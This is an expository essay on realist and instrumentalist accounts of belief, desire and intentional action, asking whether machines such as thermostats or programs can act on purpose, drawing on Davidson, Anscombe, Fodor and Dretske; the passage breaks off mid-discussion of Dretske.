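# Intentional agency in machines: realist and instrumentalist accounts of belief and desire

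## What it means to ask whether a machine acts intentionally

Intentional agency is the capacity to do things on purpose. People have it, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine could. The simplest machine they argue over is the household thermostat, which keeps a room near a chosen temperature by switching the heating on and off. John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, described a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. With the setting at 20 degrees, the heating comes on at 19 and goes off at 21. At 20 it may be on or off, depending on which limit the room reached last.

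An older mechanical thermostat contains a coiled strip of two metals that expand by different amounts as they warm, so the coil winds or unwinds as the temperature changes. Its free end carries an electrical contact. When the room cools far enough, this contact meets a fixed one, closing a circuit that opens the heater's valve. When the room warms, the coil pulls the contacts apart again, but a small magnet resists the pull, so the heater turns off at a higher temperature than the one at which it turns on. The lever on the front turns the whole coil, which changes the temperature at which the contacts meet.

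The bending of metal inside a thermostat fully explains why the heating comes on, without reference to any purpose. People still say that the thermostat is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees. Either they are speaking loosely about bending metal, in which case things merely happen in the thermostat, or the thermostat does, in some sense, act.

Philosophers ask a similar question about people. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that a person's arm goes up from the fact that the person raises it. Something must be left over, because an arm can go up without anybody raising it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of a sleeper whose arm rises because someone is tickling him. In *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), the philosopher Hong Yu Wong contrasts a hand that someone raises in greeting with a hand that rises because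 a magnetic pulse has stimulated the brain.

A line of this sort can also be drawn inside a machine. A thermostat's contacts may close because the room has cooled or because somebody has knocked the casing, and only the first looks like something the thermostat does. Wong similarly compares an output that a system produces through learning with one that a faulty circuit produces, and warns that being able to tell them apart does not yet show that the system is active in any substantial sense. Before asking which parts of a system's behaviour are its actions, one has to ask whether the system can act at all, which Wong calls the problem of agenthood. Philosophers of action have mostly passed over this problem because they took as their examples healthy adult humans, whose ability to act nobody doubts, but it has to be addressed first for infants, animals and machines.

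### Agent, intentional, intentionality

Some of the disagreement about machines is only verbal, and comes from three words.

In a very broad sense, the word "agent" applies to anything that has effects. Fire acts on a log when it burns it. In this sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* observes, agency is "virtually everywhere", and a thermostat is clearly an agent. Computer scientists use the word somewhat more narrowly. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook of artificial intelligence defines the field as the study of agents that receive percepts from their environment and perform actions, where each agent implements a function from sequences of percepts to actions. A thermostat meets this definition too, with temperatures as its percepts and switching as its action. But the definition is a starting point for engineering. Wong points out that the book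 does not defend the premise that artificial systems are agents, and adopting its vocabulary would not settle the philosophical question.

In everyday English, "intentional" means done on purpose. An intentional action is something an agent does for a reason it has, such as going to the shop because there is no milk. The reason need not be good, and the agent need not have gone over it beforehand.

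"Intentionality" is a technical term and means something else, the property of being about something. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, suggests "aboutness" as its nearest synonym. A belief about the weather has intentionality, and so does a fear of spiders or a memory of last summer, although nobody who has them need be doing anything on purpose. Words and pictures have it too. The resemblance between the terms comes from the Latin *tendere*, which carries the idea of aiming at a target, and the philosopher Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in the late nineteenth century. An intention is simply one of the many mental states that have intentionality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* takes care to explain. (Intensionality, with an s, is a logical feature of words and sentences and a separate subject.)

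Aboutness is an odd property for a physical thing to have, because most physical relations require both things to exist. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if both of them exist, and the coil in the thermostat responds only to the air that touches it. But a person can admire Sherlock Holmes, who does not exist, or think about dinosaurs, which died out long ago. So anyone who holds that a machine's inner states are about something has to explain how those states can be about things that are not acting on them, and how they can be mistaken.

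To do something on purpose, an agent must want some outcome and have some idea of how to get it. Both the desire and the idea are about something, so acting on purpose seems to require states with aboutness. Aboutness does not require action, since a sentence in a closed book is about its subject but does nothing.

### Belief and desire

Philosophers call beliefs, desires, hopes and fears propositional attitudes. Each combines an attitude with a content, and in English a "that" clause usually gives the content. In "Galileo believed that the earth moves", the attitude is belief and the content is that the earth moves. Different attitudes can share a content, as when one person believes that it will rain, another hopes it will, and a third fears it will.

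The content of a belief is also more specific than the object it is about. Hesperus and Phosphorus are two names for one planet, but somebody who does not know this can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is. To say what a person believes, we have to identify the object, how the person takes it to be, and the name or description under which the person thinks of it. This will matter when the believer is a device with no language of its own.

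Beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world, so if I believe there is milk in the fridge and there is none, the belief is false and I should change it. If I want there to be milk and there is none, nothing is wrong with the desire, and I need to get milk. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that a belief is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the person wants it.

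The usual illustration of the difference between belief and desire comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. If butter is on the shopper's list and he buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and he cannot correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. The shopper's list works like a desire and the detective's record like a belief. The example marks the difference clearly enough, though *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) argues that the direction-of-fit metaphor cannot serve as a definition of belief and desire.

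A belief or a desire explains very little by itself. Suppose Jay believes that Sally will be at tonight's party. He will stay at home if he wants to avoid her and go if he wants to see her, so the same belief can lead to opposite behaviour. Likewise, a desire to avoid Sally would not affect his evening if he did not know where she would be. The belief and the desire together give Jay a reason to act and let other people predict what he will do.

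A belief or desire does not have to be conscious at a given moment. A person can believe a fact for decades while rarely thinking of it, and most theorists have written as if beliefs and desires had no particular feel. Some disagree, including John Searle, who holds that a mental state must at least be capable of becoming conscious. But on the more common view, one can ask whether a machine has beliefs without first settling whether it is conscious, and most of the literature on artificial agency takes this approach.

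An inner state that stands for how things are, or for how they are to be, is a representation. It must be able to fail, the first kind by being false and the second by being unfulfilled. A thermostat's coil, which changes with the room's temperature, and its lever, which sets the target temperature, are obvious candidates, and McCarthy was willing to speak of the device as having beliefs and a goal. Realists and instrumentalists disagree about whether this way of speaking is more than a convenience.

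### The argument behind the question

Most discussion of machine agency relies on a short argument, often without stating it:

1. A system is an agent only if it has the capacity for intentional action.
2. A system has the capacity for intentional action only if it has beliefs and desires.
3. So a machine is an agent only if it has beliefs and desires.

The first premise is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard conception of agency. It allows for things that agents do by accident. Someone who turns on a light may alert a burglar without meaning to, but alerting the burglar is still something she did, because she turned on the light on purpose. A being that never did anything on purpose would have no accidents of this kind. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, objects that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it difficult to give a positive account of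 anything simpler. Some biologists and philosophers also attribute to bacteria a minimal agency that involves no mental states. A defender of the premise can respond by restricting the argument to intentional agency, leaving open whether there are other kinds. The conclusion is then that a machine is an *intentional* agent only if it has beliefs and desires.

The second premise rests on the link between acting on purpose and acting for a reason. If a reason consists of something the agent wants and a view about how to get it, then an agent without beliefs and desires has no reasons to act on. Many philosophers now add intentions as a further kind of state, because a person can want clean teeth for months without intending to visit the dentist. This makes the requirement stricter, and it doesn't strengthen the case for machine agency, since an intention has content just as a desire does. Christian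 List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines an intentional agent as an entity that can act in a goal-directed manner on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.

The conclusion states only a necessary condition. A machine might have beliefs and desires and still not act intentionally, for instance if they had no influence on what it did. Most philosophers of action accept a causal theory, on which the beliefs and desires must cause the behaviour in the right way.

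Wong notes that AI researchers casually attribute agency to their systems but are much more careful about attributing understanding. There is nothing wrong with this if "agent" has only its textbook sense, but if it means something that acts for reasons, then calling a system an agent already implies that it understands.

### The strong sense and the weak sense

Whether a machine acts intentionally depends on what it takes to have a belief or a desire, and philosophers disagree about that. Instrumentalists tie the ascription of mental states to success in predicting behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is "no obvious obstacle" on this view to ascribing mental states and intentional agency to artificial systems. For realists, it is "far from obvious" that doing so is justified, because it is far from obvious that artificial systems have the internal states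 that would make the ascription true.

These positions give two senses in which a machine might have beliefs and desires:

- **The strong, or realist, sense.** A system has beliefs and desires only if it has inner states with the right content and the right causal role.
- **The weak, or instrumentalist, sense.** A system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them is useful for predicting its behaviour, whatever is inside it.

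Suppose two thermostats switch the heating on and off at exactly the same moments. One has a metal coil. The other has an electronic sensor and a chip, which stores one number for the room's temperature and another for the setting, and compares them. In the weak sense, either both act intentionally or neither does, since whatever helps to predict one helps equally to predict the other. They might still differ in the strong sense. A realist may think that a stored number is a better candidate for a representation than the position of a metal strip, or may reject both, but has to look inside the thermostats to decide.

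The strong sense is also incomplete, because it requires the right inner states without specifying which ones are right. Philosophers of mind disagree sharply about what it is for a state to represent anything. "Far from obvious" therefore leaves the question open, since a realist with an undemanding theory of content may accept machines that a stricter realist rejects.

Daniel Dennett, the usual example of an instrumentalist, described his own view as a kind of realism. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) holds that belief is a perfectly objective phenomenon, though an observer can discern it only by adopting a certain predictive strategy, and he calls this position a "milder sort of realism". In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) calls it simply "mild realism". He had once used the word "instrumentalism" for his view but came to regard that choice as "a tactical error", as Stich reports in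 *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*. The weak sense therefore names a test that Dennett's writings did more than anyone's to make familiar, but it leaves out his further claim that the patterns the test picks out are really there.

Whether a machine acts intentionally matters for responsibility. Many people think responsibility requires free will, and on List's account free will requires intentional agency, alternative courses of action, and control over the choice among them. The answer may also matter for moral status. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds that, on a wide range of theories, language agents (programs that use a language model to plan and act) can have beliefs and desires, and a system with desires of its own might have a life that can go well or badly.

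## Action as behaviour caused by beliefs and desires

The view that acting on purpose requires beliefs and desires got its modern form from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's 1963 paper, which opens *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Both took intentional action as the basic notion and explained other actions in terms of it, but they disagreed about whether an agent's reasons cause what the agent does. Davidson held that they do, and his view developed into what philosophers now call the standard theory: an event is an intentional action if it is caused in the right way by beliefs, desires or intentions that make it reasonable from the agent's point of view.

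### One event, several descriptions

The earlier burglar example comes from Davidson, in whose version a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. It was intentional under the description "turning on the light" but not under "alerting the prowler". On this view, an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description, so alerting the prowler is also something the man did.

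Behaviour is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. If a woman tips out her cup of coffee, thinking it holds tea, she spills the coffee unintentionally, but the spill is still her action because she meant to empty the cup. If somebody jogs her arm and the coffee spills, the spill is not her action, because there is no description under which she did it on purpose.

Davidson applied the same test to mistakes. Nobody can misread a sign intentionally, but misreading one is still an action, because the person is trying to read it. By the same reasoning, a pocket calculator that displays a wrong sum has made this kind of mistake only if it was adding intentionally, and otherwise has just malfunctioned.

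Alvin Goldman counted four actions where Davidson counted one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that little else depends on which way of counting is chosen. On either count, the unintentional actions depend on an intentional one.

### The practical syllogism

Anscombe distinguished intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, understood as a request for the agent's reason. The question does not apply if the agent can answer "I did not know I was doing that". It still applies if the agent answers "For no particular reason", since an agent who says this accepts the question.

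Her main example is a man who is moving his arm up and down to work a pump. He is working the pump to supply a house with water, and he is supplying the water, which is poisoned, to kill the people inside. Each answer to the question "Why?" redescribes what he is doing and gives his reason for doing it under the previous description. As Thompson explains in *Intention* (1998), the man's own reasoning runs in the opposite order, from the end he wants back to the movement of his arm.

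Anscombe then supposed that the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. If he is telling the truth, poisoning the household is not his reason for pumping, even though he knows he is doing it. (Anscombe did not think that his word alone could settle what he intended.) An outcome the agent foresees is intentional only if the agent also wants it, either for itself or for the sake of something else.

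Aristotle gave reasoning of this kind the form that philosophers call the practical syllogism. One premise gives something good or wanted, the other gives a way of getting it, and the conclusion is an action. A man thinks that walks are good after lunch and that he has had lunch, and so he takes a walk. Davidson's version concerns a cook:

1. It is desirable to improve the taste of the stew.
2. Adding sage will improve its taste.
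3. So adding sage is desirable.

The first premise expresses the cook's desire rather than reporting it. "The cook wants to improve the stew" would state a fact about the cook, and nothing about what to do would follow from it. Davidson at first treated the step to the conclusion as a deduction, but gave up this view to make sense of moral conflict and of people who act against their better judgement.

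Neither Anscombe nor Davidson thought that agents normally recite such arguments to themselves. Anscombe said it would be absurd to set them out in full, and took them to describe an order among a person's actions, not a train of thought. For Davidson, it is enough that the cook has attitudes from which he could have reasoned to adding the sage, if he had been aware of them and had the time.

### Primary reasons

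Davidson matched the two premises to two mental states, and called the pair a primary reason. One is a belief. The other is a "pro attitude", a deliberately broad term that covers desires, urges, moral principles, tastes and passing whims. A man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing, and the yen still counts. In slightly simplified form, the definition is this:

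An agent's primary reason for doing A, under the description *d*, consists of a pro attitude towards actions with some property and a belief that A, under *d*, has that property.

For the man at the switch, *d* is "flipping the switch" and F is the property of turning on the light. He wants to do something that turns on the light, and he believes that flipping the switch will do it. Together these states make the action reasonable from his point of view. Davidson says they "rationalise" it, which does not imply that the man is making excuses. They do not rationalise the action under the description "alerting the prowler", because he does not believe that alerting a prowler would turn on a light.

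The desire in such a pair is general. Many different movements, made a little earlier or later or with the other hand, would have satisfied the man's desire for light, so the object of his desire cannot be the particular event that took place.

The belief that explains an action has to reflect how the agent sees the situation, even if the agent is mistaken. Davidson imagines a man who wants to fly to London, England, and boards a plane marked "London" that is bound for London, Ontario. His reasons explain why he boarded the plane marked "London", but he did not intentionally board a plane for Ontario. An observer who knew only where the plane was going would get his intention wrong, and the same could happen with a machine if the observer knew its surroundings but not how it represented them.

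### The argument that reasons are causes

When Davidson wrote his paper, many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not be causes. Anscombe held that a motive "is not a cause at all". On the usual view, giving a reason makes an action intelligible by showing its point, much as we understand why a driver has raised an arm when we learn that the driver is signalling a turn. Davidson agreed that reasons do this, but thought it left something out. His argument runs in five steps:

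1. Someone who acts for a reason has a desire and a belief that make the action reasonable from their point of view.
2. A person can have such a desire and belief, and perform the action, and still not perform it for that reason.
3. So acting for a reason takes something more than having the reason and performing the action.
4. The only satisfactory account of this further element is that the reason causes the action.
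5. So the reasons for which people act are causes of their actions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the second step with the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants cream soda and believes Gus sells it. Either pair of states would make the trip reasonable, but suppose he went for the haircut. The cream soda was then a reason he had, but not the reason he went. What he wanted and believed cannot explain this difference, since both pairs fit the trip equally well. According to Davidson, the difference is that only the first pair caused the trip.

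Larry could even be wrong about which reason he acted on. Davidson describes someone who poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to have him out of the way. The poisoner may be mistaken about which motive led to the poisoning.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Davidson's main argument for that step, as Speaks notes in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (2004), is that there is no real alternative. Davidson said openly that only the causal account promised to explain the connection between reasons and actions. The argument is therefore only as strong as the case against rival accounts.

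A. I. Melden, one of the philosophers Davidson was answering, thought we explain why the driver raises his arm simply by redescribing the movement as signalling, given the road, the approaching turn and the rules of traffic. But a driver who knows he ought to signal might raise his arm at that moment to wave to a friend. The redescription gives his reason only if he raised his arm in order to signal, and we still need to explain the relation that "in order to" expresses.

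Melden also argued that causes must be logically independent of their effects, whereas wanting to signal and signalling intentionally are connected by definition. The usual answer is that logical connections hold between descriptions of events, while causal connections hold between the events themselves. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sunshine and the burn are still two separate things, and one causes the other.

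H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré raised a different difficulty. Causal claims seem to imply general laws, and there is no law that people always give in to threats. Davidson replied that we can know a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. Some law must cover the case, but it need not mention rocks or windows. Likewise, the laws behind human action need not mention beliefs or desires, and may be neurological, chemical or physical. In a machine, they could be laws of electronics.

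*Reasons, actions, and the will* credits Davidson with demolishing the old consensus through these replies and making causalism the dominant view. But showing that reasons can be causes does not show that they must be, and some philosophers have since tried to draw Davidson's distinction without causation. Carl Ginet holds that an intention accompanying the action picks out the reason, whether or not the intention causes anything. Others appeal to what the agent would have done in different circumstances. Suppose Mary eats asparagus, which is both delicious and healthy. If she would have eaten it even if it were not delicious, but not if it were not healthy, then health was her reason. On this account, these facts about what she would have done depend on the purposes in her action, which do not reduce to causes.

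Most philosophers of action are not persuaded. When one thing would not have happened without another, we normally look for a causal connection to explain why, and it is hard to see why Mary's case should be an exception. Ginet's proposal has a similar problem, because if the intention has no effect on the behaviour, it is unclear what makes it the intention behind that behaviour and not just one the person has at the time. Neither objection is decisive, and *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* (2004) argues that the standard argument for causalism fails. The causal theory has the advantage of relying on causation, which everybody already needs to explain ordinary events such as a window breaking.

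### Deviant causal chains

Even if reasons must be causes, a movement can be caused by the right beliefs and desires without being an intentional action. Davidson gives the example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief rationalise letting go, and they cause his hands to open, but he does not let go on purpose.

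Roderick Chisholm described a nephew who intends to kill his uncle for the inheritance. On the way to his uncle's house, he accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. His intention leads to the death he wanted, but he does not kill his uncle intentionally.

Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains. The nephew is driving on purpose when the chain goes wrong, so he is acting, and the deviance is in how his action causes the death. The climber does not act at all. His beliefs and desires cause a movement that would have been an action if they had caused it in the normal way.

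The usual repair for the nephew's case is to require that events follow the agent's plan, at least roughly. He did not plan to run anybody over on the road. This does little for the climber, whose intended result was just the loosening of his own hands, so philosophers have proposed further conditions:

- **Proximate cause.** The intention must cause the movement directly, with nothing like an attack of nerves in between.
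- **Sensitivity.** The movement must be able to vary with the circumstances. Somebody who lets go of a rope on purpose would do it differently if the rope were sticky, but the climber's hands would just open.
- **Guidance.** The agent must control the movement while it is going on. Harry Frankfurt, who proposed this, thought that causal theories looked too much at what comes before an action.

An agent can guide an action without constantly intervening in it. Ferrero points out in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency* that a sailor can let the wind move the boat and still exercise agency by watching the course and standing ready to correct it.

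Davidson despaired of spelling out "the right way", and Keil defends that pessimism in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*. Goldman thought the task belonged to empirical science. No solution has won general agreement, which gives non-causalists a reply to Davidson. He had complained that they could not explain the "because" in "he did it because he wanted a haircut", and Speaks asks whether an unexplained "right way" leaves Davidson any better off. He is somewhat better off, since he can at least say what kind of relation is involved, but he has only a necessary condition for intentional action, not a full definition.

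The problem arises for machines too. Suppose a robot arm is holding a crate and its controller stores the goal of putting the crate down. Working out how to do this draws so much current that the gripper loses power and the crate falls. The stored goal caused the release, but not in a way that makes it intentional. An engineer could check for sensitivity by changing the crate's weight or position and seeing whether the release adapts.

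### Intentions

Davidson first thought that an intention consisted only of a suitable belief and desire and the action they cause. He later saw a difficulty in what he called pure intending, where someone seems to have an intention but never acts on it. For example, someone may intend to build a squirrel house and never pick up a hammer. Davidson concluded that intending is a distinct attitude, and identified it with an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable.

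Michael Bratman thought this still missed much of what intentions do. Suppose you find a holiday in Daytona Beach and one in Poughkeepsie equally attractive. No judgement about which is better will settle the matter, but you can still form an intention to go to Daytona Beach. Deliberation then stops, which is useful to a being with limited time to think. The intention also gives you something to plan around, such as how long to stay and which hotel to book. It can do this only if it is fairly stable, because there is no point in booking a hotel if you expect to change your mind. A desire neither ends deliberation nor gives you something to plan around. And if you can take only one of the holidays, you can still want both without inconsistency, but you cannot sensibly intend to take both.

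Many philosophers now accept that intentions do not reduce to beliefs and desires, though some still defend the simpler picture. Sergio Tenenbaum argues that a special state of future-directed intention is unnecessary, because the rational requirements on carrying out a plan are the same as those on any action already in progress.

The causal theory can accommodate either view. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* emphasises that the theory does not depend on reducing motivation to beliefs and desires. In a common version, a desire and a belief together cause an intention, and the intention causes the movement. Bratman's work suggests that machines that are supposed to plan ahead would need, besides representing goals, to commit to some of them and keep to the commitment while they work out the details.

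### A checklist for any system

Although all of these examples involve people, the theory can be stated for any system. To act intentionally, a system needs:

1. a state that represents how things are;
2. a state that represents a goal;
3. a fit between the two that makes the behaviour reasonable;
4. causation of the right kind, running from those states to the behaviour.

A lawn sprinkler on a timer lacks the first item. It comes on in the rain because nothing in it represents whether the grass is wet. O'Brien, in *Intentional agency* (2019), imagines a bee that lacks the second item, a desire. Sensing nectar directly triggers its flight, so the bee keeps trying to reach the nectar despite plentiful evidence of a barrier. If it had a desire, information that the nectar was out of reach could suppress that desire and free the bee to do something else. The man at the switch has a belief and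 a desire, but they do not fit his behaviour under the description "alerting the prowler". The climber lacks only the fourth item.

Nothing on the list mentions biology. The system only has to be organised so that the right states would cause the right movements in the right way. Davidson argued that our most basic actions are bodily movements, but he stretched "movement" to cover standing fast, deciding and even computing, so his claim excludes very little.

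The list does not mention consciousness either. Davidson's cook can add the sage intentionally without being aware of the attitudes that lead him to do it. Few philosophers would accept that all our actions might be like this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but the theory as it stands does not rule it out. Someone who thinks a machine must be conscious to act needs to add a fifth item, or to argue that only conscious beings can have the states in the first two items.

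O'Brien asks whether a system could have the right states and still not be an agent. She describes a computer with belief-like states and with desire-like states that its designer gave it. In a certain informational state, one of these desires has an 80 per cent chance of being suppressed and a 20 per cent chance of guiding the computer's behaviour. Neither the designer nor the surroundings fully determine what the computer does, but O'Brien finds it unclear whether the computer itself controls its behaviour or is just a place where some events cause others.

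Philosophers call this the problem of the disappearing agent, and they usually raise it about people. If a chain of events inside a computer leaves out the computer, the same would seem to be true of a person. Defenders of the causal theory answer that the beliefs and desires belong to the agent and guide the movement throughout. Alfred Mele adds that a human agent is just a human being who acts, so no inner state has to serve as the agent. If this works for people, it ought to work for a machine that really has beliefs and desires. But defenders can also say that O'Brien's "belief-like" and "desire-like" states are too simple, and that a richer psychology would remove much of the worry. In that case, a machine might need much more than O'Brien's computer has.

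How much more depends on what it takes to have the states in the first two items, which the standard theory leaves open. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires. Others ascribe them to animals whenever doing so best explains the animals' behaviour. But it can be hard to tell whether an animal has a desire, which represents a goal, or only a drive, which may be a simpler mechanism that represents nothing. Most defenders of the theory are realists. An instrumentalist can accept the same list, but would have to explain how a belief ascribed because it helps predict behaviour could be a cause, as the fourth item requires.

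## Realism: beliefs as inner states with content and causal power

For realists, a machine acts intentionally only if it contains distinct belief states, each of which it could lose while keeping the others. Each belief must also have content and cause behaviour because of that content.

Fred Dretske illustrated the last demand with a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The word she sings has a meaning, but its sound would shatter the glass whatever the word meant. If beliefs caused behaviour in this way, their contents would not help explain it. But when Jay stays at home because he believes Sally will be at the party, it matters that his belief is about Sally.

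It is hard to see how even people meet this demand. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, describes raising an arm to turn on a computer. Nerves and muscles presumably explain why the arm moved, so it is unclear what the intention to write a paper adds to the explanation. The same worry arises for a machine, because we can explain each of its movements by its circuits without mentioning what any of its states is about.

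The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that an agent must be able to combine the contents of its states in inference, using them as premises in practical reasoning. A state that could only trigger one movement would not be much like a belief.

### Fodor's language of thought

The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) gave the most literal account of how inner states could do all this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* describes his position as intentional realism together with a representational theory of mind. On this theory, to believe that there is milk in the fridge is to have a symbol in one's head with that meaning, which functions in one's thinking as a belief. To want there to be milk in the fridge is to have the same symbol functioning as a desire.

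Two people share a belief if their heads contain symbols of the same type, much as two copies of a book contain the same sentence. The theory also explains how someone can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is. The person has two symbols for the same planet, and only one of them occurs in the belief.

Fodor thought these symbols were like sentences because they have separable parts. The word "red" can be removed from "a red dog", leaving "a dog", but the red cannot be removed so easily from a picture of a red dog, because the same patch of the picture shows both the colour and the shape. The symbols do not belong to English or any other spoken language, and Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, compare them to a computer's machine language.

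On this view, thinking is computation over the symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* states the crucial condition that the operations are causally sensitive only to the symbols' syntax, meaning their form and arrangement. Suppose a person has one symbol meaning "there is no coffee at home" and another meaning "if there is no coffee at home, I should stop at the shop". A mechanism that responds only to form can detect that the first symbol matches the part of the second that follows "if", and then produce a copy of the rest. It does this without using the symbols' meanings, but the new symbol will be true if the first two are.

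This gives Fodor a way for content to matter in a physical system. The symbols have their effects through their forms, and the system is organised so that those effects fit what the symbols mean. Critics replied that this leaves content with no causal role. Stephen Stich argued in the 1980s that psychology could keep the syntax and drop the contents. Fodor answered that psychological laws connect contents with behaviour, and that computation is only the mechanism by which those laws hold. On this view, contents can affect behaviour through computation, just as rivers really do wear away their banks through the physics of water and grains of soil.

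Two arguments, both modelled on Noam Chomsky's arguments about language, support the claim that thought has this structure.

The argument from productivity starts from people's ability to think indefinitely many new thoughts with a finite stock of concepts. Most readers have never wondered how much fresh citrus fruit goes to Antarctic research stations each year, but they can do so now. Building endlessly many representations from a finite base requires rules for combining parts that can apply again to their own results. The argument's weakness, as Porot and Mandelbaum point out, is that nobody has endlessly many thoughts. Lives and memories are limited, so the argument rests on what the mind could do in principle.

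The argument from systematicity avoids this difficulty. Anyone who can think that Louise called Abdel can also think that Abdel called Louise, and the same goes for almost any relation. We should expect this if thoughts have parts that can change places, but it would be a coincidence if each thought were a single unstructured state. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn developed the argument in 1988, relying mostly on evidence from language. Such evidence is not available for animals or infants, so they also offered a version based on learning, in which a creature that can learn that one thing stands in a relation to another can also learn the reverse.

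None of this excludes machines. An ordinary computer program manipulates structured symbols according to their form, so it meets Fodor's structural requirement more obviously than a brain does. A neural network consists of many simple connected units and contains no visible sentences. It might still implement a language of thought, as Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed, or it might achieve similar results without one.

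But structure alone does not give a symbol meaning, so Fodor needed a separate account of content, which Robert Cummins examines in *Covariance II*. The basic idea is that a symbol means whatever reliably causes it, so a symbol that cows cause means "cow". But a horse on a dark night may also cause it. If every cause contributes to the meaning, the symbol means "cow or horse on a dark night", and applying it to the horse is not a mistake. Fodor's answer to this disjunction problem was that horses cause the symbol only because cows do. If cows stopped causing it, horses would too, but cows would still cause it if horses stopped. The symbol therefore means "cow", and applying it to a horse is an error.

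### The paramecium argument

If states inside people represent things, there must be some limit on what else has representations. Silvers (1989), in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope*, reports Fodor's admission that without a principled limit there would be no good reason to deny representations to paper clips.

Fodor tried to supply the limit in 1986 with the paramecium, a single-celled organism that swims away from bright light. His argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of property. A property is nomic if things fall under laws of nature because they have it, as they do with mass or light intensity. Being a crumpled shirt is not nomic. Crumpled shirts obey plenty of laws, but because of their weight or their chemistry, never because they are crumpled shirts. The argument then runs:

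1. A paramecium's movements are responses to the intensity of light, which is a nomic property, so a law can connect the light directly with the movement.
2. People respond to things as crumpled shirts, for instance by ironing them.
3. No law can connect being a crumpled shirt directly with ironing, since being a crumpled shirt is not a nomic property.
4. So something else must make the connection. The person represents the thing as a crumpled shirt, and a law connects that representation, together with the person's other mental states, with the ironing.

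On Fodor's account, a creature has mental representations if it can respond selectively to non-nomic properties, which are properties that do not figure in laws of nature. Paramecia cannot do this, and Fodor put thermostats in the same class.

It is hard to tell which property a creature is responding to. Someone could insist that the paramecium avoids the sun, and that when it swims away from a lamp it has mistaken the lamp for the sun. Being the sun is not a nomic property, so the paramecium would then have representations. Conversely, every time a person recognises a shirt, the light reaching the eye has physical properties that would explain the recognition on that occasion. To choose between these descriptions, we seem to need to know already whether the creature represents anything, which makes the test circular.

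Fodor admitted that he had no strict criterion, but he offered some signs: a creature may say that it sees a shirt, its behaviour may correlate with shirts more closely than with any particular set of physical properties, and other creatures may receive the same light and do nothing. These signs separate people from paramecia well enough, but Silvers finds that counterexamples leave the argument inconclusive.

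Machines make the argument harder to use. A program that labels photographs can recognise shirts of many colours, in many positions and lighting conditions, and so shows at least the second of Fodor's signs. The program makes mistakes when the typical features of shirts are misleading, and a defender might conclude that it detects only those features, but people make mistakes for the same reason.

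### Dretske's account of learned representation

Fodor began with the structure of thought and then looked for a source of content. Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) starts with content and tries to show in the same account how content affects what a creature does. Take Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, whose example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Dretske's account of the bird has three steps:

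1. **Indication.** The bird's visual system goes into a certain state, C, when there is a red pellet in front of it. In Dretske's sense, C indicates a red pellet if, given the normal background conditions, the probability that a pellet is there when C occurs is 1.
2. **Recruitment.** While exploring, the bird pecks at a pellet and finds it good to eat. Learning builds a connection from C to pecking. It does so because C indicates pellets, since pecking would not have paid off if C had occurred at random.
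3. **Representation.** C now has the function of indicating red pellets, and so it represents that a red pellet is there. Dretske counts it as a belief.

The third step explains how a belief can be false. Indication cannot be false, because C does not indicate a pellet when there is none, but a state can fail to perform its function. Suppose that after the bird has learned, somebody scatters red beads on the ground. The beads put the bird into state C and it pecks. C still has the function of indicating pellets, but there are none, so the bird's belief is false.

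Desire comes in at the second step. The bird tends to form connections between its inner states and whatever movements bring it food, and Dretske identifies this tendency with a basic desire for food. Both the belief and the desire help explain why C came to cause pecking.

Dretske distinguishes two kinds of cause to show that this is compatible with nerves and muscles also causing behavior. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, he gives the example of a computer mouse, whose movement triggers the movement of the cursor. The hardware and the programming are the structuring causes, which explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor. Likewise, events in the bird's nervous system trigger each peck, while the bird's history of learning explains why those events lead to pecking rather than, say, singing. Reasons are structuring causes, so they can help explain behavior that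 the nerves trigger.

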